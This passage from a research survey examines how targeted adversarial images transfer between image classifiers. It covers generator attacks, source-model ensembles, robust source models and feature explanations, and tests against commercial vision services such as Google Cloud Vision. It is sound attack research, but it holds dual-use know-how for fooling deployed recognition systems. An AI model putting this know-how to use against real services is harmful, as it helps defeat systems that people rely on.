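Naseer and colleagues' generator, TTP, learns from two sets of pictures: 50,000 ordinary photographs and 1,300 photographs of the target class. It alters the ordinary photographs within the l-infinity limit, and a source model with fixed weights processes both sets. Training makes the source model's outputs for the altered photographs resemble its outputs for the target photographs. If P and Q are these two output distributions, the main loss is

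KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the distributions match. A second term applies the same comparison to rotated, cropped or recoloured photographs. A third compares how similar the pictures within each set are to one another.

With ResNet-50 as the source, TTP had an average targeted success rate of about 80% on four other networks. An earlier generator, CDA, reached 69%, and the best attack that optimised each image separately reached 15%. The gap between generators and per-image attacks is probably overstated, because per-image attacks at the time usually stopped too early. On DenseNet-121, TTP reached 81.6%, not far above the 72.5% that the logit loss later reached with enough steps, though the two results used different images and targets.

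Each generator serves only one target class and one source model. Training makes 20 passes over 50,000 photographs and a transformed copy of each, producing about 2 million altered images. A 300-step attack could alter about 6,700 images with the same number of gradient calculations. A generator therefore suits an attacker who wants thousands of pictures to receive one label, but not one who needs a different label for every picture. Some later generators handle several target classes, though *Everywhere Attack* notes that covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would still take prohibitive time and storage.

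#### Training the source models to disagree

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start from a bound on how often a targeted attack fails:

failure on victim ≤ failure on source + largest disagreement between any two accurate networks + a small term

If an attack fails against the source network on 5% of images, and any two accurate networks disagree on at most 30% of the altered images, then the attack fails against the victim network on at most about 35%. An attacker can therefore look for altered images on which accurate networks agree.

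The M3D attack trains a generator against two copies of the source model, alternating between two steps. One step updates the copies so that their predictions on the altered images differ as much as possible while they still classify ordinary photographs correctly. The other updates the generator so that both copies predict the target class and their predictions match more closely. Weaknesses specific to one set of weights disappear as the copies change, so the generator has to exploit more stable ones.

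The bound does not guarantee success on a real victim model. Two copies can show only part of the disagreement possible among all accurate networks, and that disagreement is very large for ordinary targeted images. The bound also fits targeted attacks better than untargeted ones, because an untargeted attack can succeed on two networks even if they predict different wrong labels.

### Attacking several source models at once

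Liu and colleagues introduced the most direct form of variation in 2016. They attacked four of their five networks together and tested the images on the fifth. For a targeted attack, they lowered

−log((p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4)

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives the target class. The table shows the results on the held-out network. The single-source column gives the range over the other four networks as sources.

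| Victim | Targeted, one source | Targeted, four sources | Untargeted, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

Using four sources raised the average targeted rate across the victims from 1.6% to 32.4%. The root-mean-square change also grew, from about 23 levels to about 30, but that cannot explain the improvement, because larger changes had not helped with only one source.

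The untargeted rate rose from 80% to 97%, even though the change to the image shrank to about 17 levels. The gap between the untargeted and targeted rates therefore narrowed only from 78 to 65 percentage points, and the targeted images still had the advantage of a much larger change.

When an attack averages the networks' probabilities, its loss can be low even if it fails on one of them. If three networks assign the target class a probability of 1 and the fourth assigns it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29, so fooling the fourth network would lower the loss only slightly. In Liu and colleagues' tests, some images failed on networks that were used in the attack.

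Wei and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they kept the l-infinity limit at 16 levels throughout. Using the logit loss and three source models, they reached targeted success rates of 82.2% on VGG-16 and 29.1% on Inception v3, compared with 62.8% and 9.6% for the best single source. Combining fairly similar source models can also help. For Naseer and colleagues' generator, replacing one VGG network with four VGGs of different depths raised the targeted success rate on DenseNet-121 from 45.8% to 71.4%.

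Adding source models does not always help. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran a plain ensemble attack that appears to use four convolutional networks for both untargeted and targeted attacks. On four transformers, its average untargeted success rate was 54.4%, more than twice that of the plain momentum attack with one source model, but its average targeted rate was only 0.6%. MBA, a Bayesian method that samples many variants of a source model, reached 71.0% untargeted and 40.7% targeted on the same transformers. Evidently, a few fixed networks can still share enough quirks for a targeted attack to overfit them.

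#### From one source model to 64

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how success grows as an attacker adds sources. They drew between 1 and 64 networks from a varied collection and tested the images on seven others, including Swin and ConvNeXt models. The targeted attack used 100 photographs, a limit of 8/255 and 40 steps. The success rate closely followed

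T = a·log(N) + C

where N is the number of source models, a depends mainly on the victim's architecture, and C depends on the target and other settings. Every doubling of N therefore adds the same number of percentage points.

The total gain was more than 30 points over six doublings, an average of more than 5 points per doubling. At exactly 5 points per doubling, going from 60% to 90% would take another six doublings, or 4,096 source models in all. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since it would eventually exceed 100%.

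These results may overstate how often the attacks would succeed if the target were a single ImageNet class. The targets were "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" and "bird", and birds alone cover 59 ImageNet classes. The task would be easier if any of those 59 counted as "bird".

The same formula described untargeted attacks, but only after the researchers cut the budget to 2/255, because at larger budgets the success rate quickly reached 100% and could not rise further. Even with many source models, a targeted attack needs a much larger budget than an untargeted one to reach a similar success rate.

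How the attack combines gradients also matters. If 64 networks have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the average has a cosine of only 0.125 with each gradient, so a step along it makes slow progress on every network. In the experiments, the plain average shrank towards zero as the number of sources grew. The researchers therefore used a method that favours directions on which the gradients agree. Only methods that handle conflicts between gradients followed the straight-line trend.

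Their theory is of little use at these sample sizes. It estimates the excess loss from using N sources instead of all possible ones as about D/(2N), where D is the number of colour values in the picture. With 64 sources and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 1,180, while guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9. The bound by Yao and colleagues improves with simpler source models as well as with more of them.

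### Current targeted success rates at 16/255

Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark compares most of these methods on the same scale, with ResNet-50 as the default source model. Its overall average covers 13 systems: the source itself, seven ordinary victim models and five defended systems. The third column below covers only the seven ordinary victims.

| Attack | All 13 systems | Seven ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victim |
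|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 10.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 13.3% | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| TTP | 29.9% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| CFM | 37.7% | 47.6% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 41.3% | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| M3D | 46.8% | 61.9% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 56.6% | 77.6% | 0.2% |

Including the source model inflates the average for weak attacks. SU's perfect score on ResNet-50, the source model, contributes 7.7 points to its average of 10.8. For strong attacks, the defended systems lower the average instead.

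L2T, originally an untargeted attack, beats every method designed for targeted attacks. It needs neither photographs of the target class nor a separate generator for each target. The ranking could change if attackers combined methods. For instance, in the tests in *Everywhere Attack*, adding its method to CFM raised the average success rate from 60.9% to 69.8% with ResNet-50 as the source model.

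Adversarial training stopped nearly all of these attacks. Cleaning images with a denoising network was a much weaker defence, with targeted success rates of 54% for CFM and 80% for M3D.

### Target-class features or less overfitting

Researchers explain these gains in two ways. Naseer and colleagues think that earlier attacks relied too much on the source model's class boundaries, which differ between networks, and that a perturbation transfers when it carries patterns typical of the target class. Byun and colleagues emphasise overfitting, arguing that attacks fail on victim models because they exploit a few features that matter only to the source model.

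The generators provide good evidence that the perturbations contain patterns of the target class. TTP worked about as well when trained on paintings instead of photographs, so its perturbations depend little on the pictures it starts from. It also worked with a source model trained without labels, which therefore had no class boundaries to exploit. In the experiments with up to 64 source models, perturbations looked more like the target object as the number of sources grew.

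The results with CFM are the best evidence that attacks overfit to the source model. CFM uses no photographs chosen to show the target class. It raised the success rate on the source model, ResNet-50, only from 98.0% to 98.4%, but raised the rate on nine other networks from 44.0% to 72.0%. The attack without CFM was already strong enough on ResNet-50, but the perturbations it found there often failed on other networks.

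The two accounts are compatible because the source model's weights already contain information about the target class. Variation can remove patterns specific to one network and leave those that several networks associate with the target. L2T's lead over M3D and TTP suggests that an attacker can find such patterns without photographs of the target, but it does not show that the patterns are unimportant.

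Wei and colleagues tested whether a perturbation carries its target class to other photographs, but only on the source model. Repeating the test on victim models, with and without CFM, could measure how much of CFM's gain comes from patterns that work across photographs, rather than from making each perturbation work more reliably on its own photograph.

The target-class features that TTP adds need not form a recognisable object. Naseer and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-50 models with different amounts of adversarial training. With a budget of 16 levels, its success rate fell to 4.6% when the model was trained against changes of half a level, and to 0.6% when it was trained against changes of one level. Doubling the budget to 32 levels raised these rates to 46.8% and 16.4%. At 16 levels, the patterns strongly push ordinary networks towards the target class, but they rarely work on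 networks that are even slightly robust.

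## Experiments on the source model's training and architecture

Most attempts to improve targeted transfer change only the attack, but changing how the source model is trained can help as much. In one experiment, using a very slightly robust ResNet-50 as the source model raised the targeted success rate on VGG-16 from 40.0% to 78.8%, with the same attack and budget. The usual explanation is that training determines which image features a network relies on, and a targeted attack needs the source and the victim to rely on the same ones.

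### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines these terms for a classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if this remains true after the worst change the attacker may make:

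average of [ minimum over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.8 for a feature that measures ear shape, and an allowed change can shift it by at most 0.2. The worst-case average is 0.6, so the feature is robust. If a fine texture averages 0.5 but an allowed change can shift it by 2, its worst-case average is −1.5, so the texture is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both features because it doesn't account for attacks.

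To test whether adversarial changes contain useful features, the paper altered every CIFAR-10 training picture with a small targeted attack on an ordinary network, then replaced the true label with the target. In the strictest version, the target was always the next class in the list, so each kind of visible object was always paired with the same wrong label. A new network trained on these pictures still labelled 43.7% of unaltered test pictures correctly. When the paper attacked a robust network instead, the new network labelled 5.8% correctly and mostly learned to give each object the next class's label.

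Accuracy was higher with random targets than with targets chosen by a fixed rule, but *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that faint robust features account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random targets. The fixed rule avoids this problem because the robust features then point away from the correct class.

The same paper links these features to transfer using five architectures trained on the altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. This held for untargeted and targeted attacks, so shared non-robust features probably matter for both. However, five architectures is a small sample, and the result does not explain why targeted attacks transfer less often.

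### Targeted images that almost never transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built targeted images that fool one network without using features that others share. The attack lowers

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the source model, t the target class, y the true label, and the fᵢ are ten other networks with the same architecture. The first term pushes the source towards the target. The second keeps the other ten on the true label.

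Two attacks can succeed almost equally often on the source model but transfer at very different rates. In an experiment where all the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and the l-infinity budget was 8 levels, plain PGD reached the target for 99.6% of images on the source and 52.1% on a newly trained ResNet-18. Nakkiran's attack reached it for 98.6% on the source and only 0.8% on the new network.

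New networks also learned nothing useful from the non-transferring images. In a repeat of the relabelling experiment, a network trained on Nakkiran's images labelled 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on plain PGD images.

Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial images exploit bugs, meaning accidents of one network's weights. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, since networks trained on the images that did not transfer also learned nothing useful. The two views are compatible. On the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer, the experiment shows that a targeted attack can succeed on its source model without transferring. However, the second term would presumably suppress untargeted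 transfer too, and Nakkiran reports only the targeted rate.

#### How common such images are

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often an ordinary targeted attack finds the kind of bugs Nakkiran looked for. They trained four more copies of the source from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack. They divided the difference by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack barely changed the copies' output, and a score of 1 means it changed the output as much as switching to an ordinary picture of the other class typically would.

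The table gives the share of successful images with a score below 0.1, for ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and 100 steps of targeted PGD.

| Budget | Ordinary source | Robust source |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Bugs are common at small perturbation budgets, which may be one reason so few targeted images transfer at 4/255. In the ordinary network, bugs have almost disappeared by 8/255, so on this evidence they cannot explain much of the gap at 16/255.

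That conclusion has two limits. The copies share the source's architecture, so a weakness common to all ResNet-50s would not count as a bug, even though attacks exploiting it might fail against a transformer. The score also rises when the copies predict any other label, so an image of a dog aimed at "truck" would score highly even if every copy classified it as a cat. The score therefore measures something closer to untargeted transfer.

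Crawford and colleagues also took finished adversarial images and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary targeted images kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to their original label. This may help explain why random resizing during an attack improves transfer so much.

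### Slightly robust source models

If ordinary networks rely on partly different features, an attacker could look for a source model whose features more victim models share. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested using robust networks as sources. It proposed that the small patterns ordinary networks respond to are usually entangled with larger, robust patterns, and found that both untargeted and targeted attacks transferred better from robust sources.

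Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested how much robustness in the source model works best for transfer. They used ten versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and nine trained against changes with an l2 length between 0.01 and 5. Spread evenly over a 224×224 picture, a length of 0.1 changes each colour value by about 0.07 levels and a length of 1 by about 0.7, so the "slightly robust" models were trained against very small changes. The attack itself could change each value by up to 16 levels.

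The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with targets assigned at random so that each class was the target exactly once. Every attack ran for 300 steps with momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing. The table gives targeted success rates, and its third column shows the average over eight convolutional networks, including VGG-16. CLIP labels a picture by choosing the class name that matches it best.

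| Loss | Training of source (l2) | Eight convolutional networks | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Ordinary | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 53.5% | 59.4% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 61.2% | 69.3% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Logit | Ordinary | 43.2% | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Logit | 0.1 | 72.6% | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Logit | 1 | 57.4% | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

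With the logit loss, success on all eight convolutional networks was higher at a robustness level of 0.1 than at 1, and kept falling as robustness increased further. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source does not use many of the non-robust features that ordinary victims use, so the attack does not change them. Attacks on the two transformers, ViT and CLIP, succeeded more often with the more robust source.

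The best amount of robustness also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, attacks transferred more successfully to six of the eight convolutional networks from the source trained at 1 than from the one trained at 0.1. The logit loss's lead over cross-entropy on these networks shrank from 30 points to 19 and then became a deficit of 4. Retraining the source and changing the loss may therefore partly fix the same problem.

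The absolute success rates depend on the particular networks. With the logit loss, Springer and colleagues' ordinary source model reached 40.0% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on Inception v3, while Zhao and colleagues measured 62.7% and 9.4%. The gains within Springer and colleagues' table are much more reliable than comparisons with other papers, because only the source model's training changes within the table.

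#### The effect on the gap

Springer and colleagues measured untargeted success on ImageNet using the images from their targeted attacks, without running separate untargeted attacks. They counted every wrong label as a success, including errors the victim models would have made without an attack. Attacks from slightly robust source models succeeded more often than those from the ordinary one by this measure too.

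The targeted rates still limit how large the gap between untargeted and targeted success could be for these images. On VGG-16, the gap could be up to 60 points with the ordinary source and the logit loss, but only up to about 21 points with the source trained at 0.1. On CLIP, where the targeted rate is 11.2%, the gap could be almost 89 points. An attack optimised for untargeted success might do better than the rescored images, so the gap between two purpose-built attacks could be wider.

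### Whether internal features transfer

A targeted image might transfer because the source and victim share most of their features, or because it relies on a few that are very easy to change. Springer and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by ignoring labels and working with the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers from which the last layer calculates the logits.

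The researchers chose 10 target photographs and 990 starting photographs, all from different classes. For each of the 9,900 pairs, they changed each pixel value in the starting photograph by up to 16 levels to bring the source's list for that photograph as close as possible to its list for the target. They then fed the altered photograph and the target to a victim and measured the cosine similarity of its two lists.

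| Victim | Ordinary source | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The similarities can be compared within a row but not between rows. CLIP's similarity with the ordinary source is 0.529, well above VGG-16's, yet targeted attacks from that source almost never worked on CLIP. Some networks probably give fairly similar lists for any two photographs, so the table would be easier to interpret if it also included the similarity of each pair before the attack.

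Within each row, similarity closely tracks the logit attack's success rate. Of the two sources trained at 0.1 and 1, the one with the higher similarity also gave the higher targeted success rate for all ten victims in the success-rate comparison. The cross-entropy attack did not follow this pattern on VGG-16, where its success rate rose from 59.4% at 0.1 to 69.3% at 1 while similarity fell. Shared features therefore explain a good part of the targeted success, but how the attack uses them also matters.

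### What else adversarial training changes

In their main experiment, Springer and colleagues varied only the source model's training and kept the architecture, photographs, targets, attack and victim models the same. The difference in training must therefore have caused the higher targeted success. It is less certain that the source model's features explain the effect.

Adversarial training also makes a network's loss change more smoothly around each image. A smoother loss could help an attacker find a good direction even if the source's features stayed the same. Demontis and colleagues had found better transfer from sources with a more stable loss. The test of internal features does not rule out this explanation, because it also follows the source's gradients.

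Crawford and colleagues' work suggests a way to separate the effect of removing bugs from that of making features more robust. They trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights whose loss barely rises when the weights change slightly. At 3/255, SAM cut the share of images scoring below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to alter features shared by the copies stayed at about 3.3 levels, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network. SAM apparently removes many bugs without making the features more robust. Repeating Springer and colleagues' attack with a SAM-trained ResNet-50 as the source would show how much of the improvement comes from removing bugs alone.

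A second uncertainty is that ResNet-50 was their only source architecture. More recent work has used others, but only for untargeted attacks.

### Robust sources in 2025 and 2026

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained robust versions of 36 networks against l-infinity changes of up to 2/255. Their transfer tests used four small networks as sources and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and a robust version. They made untargeted adversarial images at 16/255 from 2,000 photographs and reported the victims' accuracy on them.

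| Source → victim | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust → ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary → robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust → robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

The 13.2% that Awad and colleagues emphasise is low partly because the robust victims started with lower accuracy. The robust sources reduced the accuracy of robust and ordinary victims by about the same number of percentage points. More strikingly, the last two rows show that robust victims resisted images from ordinary sources quite well but had little protection against images from other robust networks.

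Robust sources gained only 6 points against ordinary victims in this untargeted test, far less than the 29 points Springer and colleagues gained in targeted success on convolutional networks. This would be expected if untargeted attacks need fewer shared features. However, the two studies used different attacks and victims, and training against 2 levels allows changes with an l2 length of up to 3, well past the optimum for the logit attack.

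Awad and colleagues also compared which parts of a picture a robust DenseNet-121 and an ordinary one relied on. For an ostrich, the robust model highlighted the head, body and legs, while the ordinary model highlighted feather texture and patches of background. This comparison illustrates the feature explanation but does not measure it.

#### Robust Swin-B and robust ResNet-50

Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured an average untargeted success rate of 78.5% at 16/255 using plain PGD with a robust Swin-B as the source. One of the victims was an ordinary Swin-B, which mislabelled 95.6% of the images. Without that victim, the average is 72.8%, still about twelve times the rate with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source.

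Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one robust. At a limit of 4/255, PGD images made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and those made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Six more elaborate attacks reached at most 2.2% and 6.4%, respectively. They conclude that a shared architecture is not enough for transfer when the training differs.

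At this budget, the robust ResNet-50 mislabelled only 32.2% of the images made on it, so most of them had failed before any transfer. The 5.6% figure is therefore not evidence that robust networks are poor sources. PGD from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time.

The Swin-B and ResNet-50 results differ in both architecture and perturbation budget, so it is unclear which of the two made the robust Swin-B so effective. Testing a robust ResNet-50 at 16/255 against the same ordinary victims would help. Targeted attacks from both robust networks would also help, because the 78.5% could include errors caused by damage to the image.

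### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring pixels, layer by layer, while vision transformers can compare distant patches from the first layer. If the two designs lead to different features, attacks should transfer less easily between them than within either family. Awad and colleagues' full results allow this comparison for untargeted attacks on ordinary victims, with ViT-Tiny as the only transformer source and ViT-Base as the only transformer victim.

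| Source → victim | Accuracy before attack | After attack, ordinary source | After attack, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 77.5% | 27.3% | 22.2% |
| Convolutional → transformer | 83.8% | 52.4% | 34.7% |
| Transformer → convolutional | 77.5% | 41.1% | 34.3% |
| Transformer → transformer | 83.8% | 33.9% | 39.5% |

With ordinarily trained sources, attacks within an architecture family did more damage than attacks between families. Robust training of the source helped most when attacks were transferred from convolutional networks to the transformer, where it lowered the victim's accuracy by a further 18 points. It weakened attacks between the two transformers. It also weakened attacks between closely related convolutional networks. The ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.4%, while the robust version reduced it only to 22.9%. When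 two networks share many non-robust features, attacks transfer less well from a source that does not use those features.

For targeted attacks, the difference between families is larger in relative terms. In Springer and colleagues' tests, the logit attack from the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded about 11 times as often on the eight convolutional networks as on ViT. With the slightly robust source trained at 0.1, it succeeded only about twice as often, although the difference remained close to 39 percentage points.

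Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested untargeted and targeted OPS attacks on the same victim models, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and an l-infinity limit of 16/255, so the results for the two goals can be compared.

| Victim | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 83.4% | 20.2% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 65.0% | 10.6% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 67.2% | 4.4% |

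The untargeted success rate was about a fifth lower on the average transformer than on the convolutional victim, and the targeted rate was more than 60% lower. In percentage points, though, the untargeted rate fell slightly more. ConvNeXt-B was the only convolutional victim, so the result may reflect that model more than convolutional networks in general.

Attacks do not always transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary ConvNeXt-B as the source, untargeted OPS images fooled ViT-B 92.8% of the time and Swin-B 96.6%. ConvNeXt-B is convolutional, but it is larger and newer than ResNet-50 and borrows several design choices from transformers. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, several targeted attacks from ResNet-50 worked better on Visformer, a transformer, than on VGG-16. Models from the two families also differ in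 size, training method and design details, and none of these studies varies those factors one at a time.

Among robust networks, transfer seems to depend more on the victim than on whether it shares the source's architecture family. At 16/255, untargeted PGD images made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled a robust ViT-B 51.4% of the time but a robust ConvNeXt-B only 19.8%. The robust ConvNeXt-B was also the hardest of the four to fool with images made on the network itself, so the low transfer rate is probably due more to its own resistance than to any mismatch with the source.

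The targeted attacks in these studies all start from a ResNet-50, so the studies don't test whether a transformer would be a better source for targeted attacks on another transformer, or whether training that source to be slightly robust would help or hurt. Awad and colleagues' untargeted result suggests that it might hurt, but that result comes from one pair of networks, and the source was trained to be much more than slightly robust.

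## Commercial services and other vision tasks

In almost every ImageNet experiment described so far, the source and victim models were trained on the same photographs and used the same 1,000 labels. Someone attacking a commercial service usually knows neither its training data nor its full list of labels. Untargeted attacks still transfer better than targeted ones to such services, and to research networks that share no labels with the source model. In face recognition, the difference is often small and targeted attacks sometimes transfer better, largely because success is defined differently.

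### Clarifai in 2016

Liu and colleagues were the first to test both untargeted and targeted transfer on a commercial service. They submitted their 100 original photographs to Clarifai, a company that sells image labelling, and judged the returned labels correct. They then submitted 100 targeted adversarial images made on VGG-16 alone and 100 made on four networks together.

Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true class for 57% of the VGG-16 images and 76% of the four-network images, but labels close to the target class for only 2% and 18%, respectively. Even with four source models, less than a quarter of the errors caused by the targeted attack were close to the target class. ResNet-152, a research network also not used in the attack, gave the exact target label to 38% of the four-network images.

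The researchers had to judge success by eye because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's. Clarifai returns several words per image, such as "cute", "sit" and "two". It labeled an image targeted at "stupa", a Buddhist monument, with "Buddha", "gold" and "temple", which is a convincing match. A stricter judge might reject the labels "window", "wall" and "old" for an image targeted at "window screen". The figures would have been more reliable if the scorers had not known the intended target.

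Liu and colleagues also submitted 200 images made for the untargeted goal, but report only that most of them transferred. The rates of 57% and 76% therefore cover errors caused by targeted images, and images made for the untargeted goal may have caused more errors. The changes to the images were also larger than a 16-level l-infinity limit allows.

### Google Cloud Vision and lists of labels

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on Google Cloud Vision within a 16-level limit. The service returns up to ten labels per picture, each with a confidence of at least 50%. These confidences do not add up to 100%, so several labels can score highly at once. Zhao and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the true class was missing from the list, and a targeted attack as successful if the target class was on it. They treated labels with similar meanings as the same class.

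This scoring breaks the rule that the targeted rate T cannot exceed the untargeted rate U. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a hamster to look like corn, and the service returns "hamster", "corn" and "food". The image counts as a targeted success but an untargeted failure. Accepting loose matches also narrows the gap between U and T, since "rodent" might count as a correct answer for the hamster and "vegetable" as a hit on the target. The confidence threshold widens the gap. If the alteration lowers the service's confidence in "hamster" below the threshold, the label drops off the list, and the attack counts as an untargeted success even if it produces no wrong label.

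*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) repeated the test with 500 photographs. Its own attack, DRA, first fine-tunes the source model so that the model's gradients more closely follow the distribution of real photographs in each class. The table combines the two sets of results. All the photographs were classified correctly before the attack.

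| Attack | Source | Photographs | True class missing | Target class present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Four networks | 100 | 51% | 7% |
| Po+Trip | Four networks | 100 | 44% | 8% |
| Logit loss | Four networks | 100 | 51% | 18% |
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 500 | 50.6% | 8.2% |
| Logit loss | ResNet-50 | 500 | 51.8% | 19.4% |
| DRA | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 500 | 86.6% | 48.6% |

The gap between the untargeted and targeted rates is 32 to 44 percentage points in every row, far too large to be due to chance in small samples. In the first three rows, Zhao and colleagues scored the same targeted images for both targeted and untargeted success. Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss more than doubled the targeted rate without changing the untargeted rate, so the two can change independently on a commercial service as well.

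Plain PGD hit the target on Google 8.2% of the time, a surprisingly high rate given that it managed only 0.6% to 2.8% on seven research networks in the same paper. The logit attack showed the opposite pattern, with 19.4% on Google and 70.8% on VGG-19, so Google is not easier to attack in general. The most likely reason for PGD's result is the scoring, which gives each image up to ten chances at a loose match. Such matches may account for several percentage points of every targeted rate in the table.

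The untargeted rates raise a similar doubt. All except DRA's lie between 44% and 52%, whether the attack used one source model or four. Perhaps almost any 16-level change removes the true class from Google's list for about half of the photographs. One could test this by submitting the same photographs with random noise, or with adversarial changes made for other pictures.

### Later targeted tests on commercial services

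Most later tests measure only targeted success, so they show progress on targeted attacks but not the gap between targeted and untargeted success. The attack in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) made Google's service return the target for 342 of 500 images (68.4%), compared with 232 for the attack it built on. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) reports a 50% targeted success rate on 100 images, counting any returned label close in meaning to the target as a success.

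The choice of accepted labels can matter as much as the choice of attack. Zhao, Chu and colleagues tested their M3D generator on five target classes, with 100 images for each.

| Target class | TTP | M3D | Accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey owl | 0% | 24% | Any of three owl labels |
| Goose | 4% | 37% | "Goose" or "geese" |
| Bulldog | 25% | 61% | "Dog" or "companion dog" |
| Parachute | 4% | 23% | "Parachute" |
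| Street sign | 26% | 47% | "Street sign" or "signage" |

Both generators did best on "bulldog" and "street sign", where a broad label such as "dog" or "signage" counted as a success. More than 110 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. If the starting photographs were spread evenly over the classes, about one in nine would have received the label "dog" without any attack. Loose matching cannot explain M3D's lead over TTP, because both were scored by the same rules.

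*S4ST* (2024) tested the S4ST scaling attack on services from Google, Microsoft (Azure) and Baidu, using five target labels and 100 photographs. The average targeted success rate was 69.6% with a single ResNet-50 as the source and 91.7% with several source models. As a control for accidental matches, the paper also reports results for unaltered photographs sent to Baidu, which never returned a target label for them. However, altered photographs may get vaguer labels, which could still match a target by accident. A stricter control would count how often each target label appears on images aimed at one of the other four.

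The rise from 18% to 68% on Google reflects both better attacks and different photographs, targets and matching rules, and Google may have changed its model in between. These results therefore do not show how much easier commercial services have become to attack. In January 2025, *Everywhere Attack* still found Google much harder to attack than research networks.

Nobody outside the company can determine the cause of that difficulty. A targeted image might fail because the service was trained on different data, resizes the picture differently, uses another architecture, or has no label for the target class. Such a test can show that images made on public networks affect a private system. Researchers can also use it to rank attacks if they submit the same photographs at about the same time, because the unknown details of the service are then the same for each attack.

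### Source and victim models with no labels in common

Inkawhich and colleagues studied one of these possible causes, differences in labels, by training the victim models themselves. They built 30 broad classes, such as "bird" and "big cat", each from five ImageNet classes. They trained the source models on 15 of the broad classes and the victims on the other 15, so the two groups shared no labels or training photographs.

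An attacker in this position has to aim at a stand-in class, as in the earlier example of aiming at "lizard" to get "snake". To find good stand-ins, Inkawhich and colleagues ran the victim models on unaltered photographs of the source model's classes and recorded the predictions. This step requires some queries to the victim, although many of the matches are easy to guess. The pattern of predictions hardly depended on the victim's architecture.

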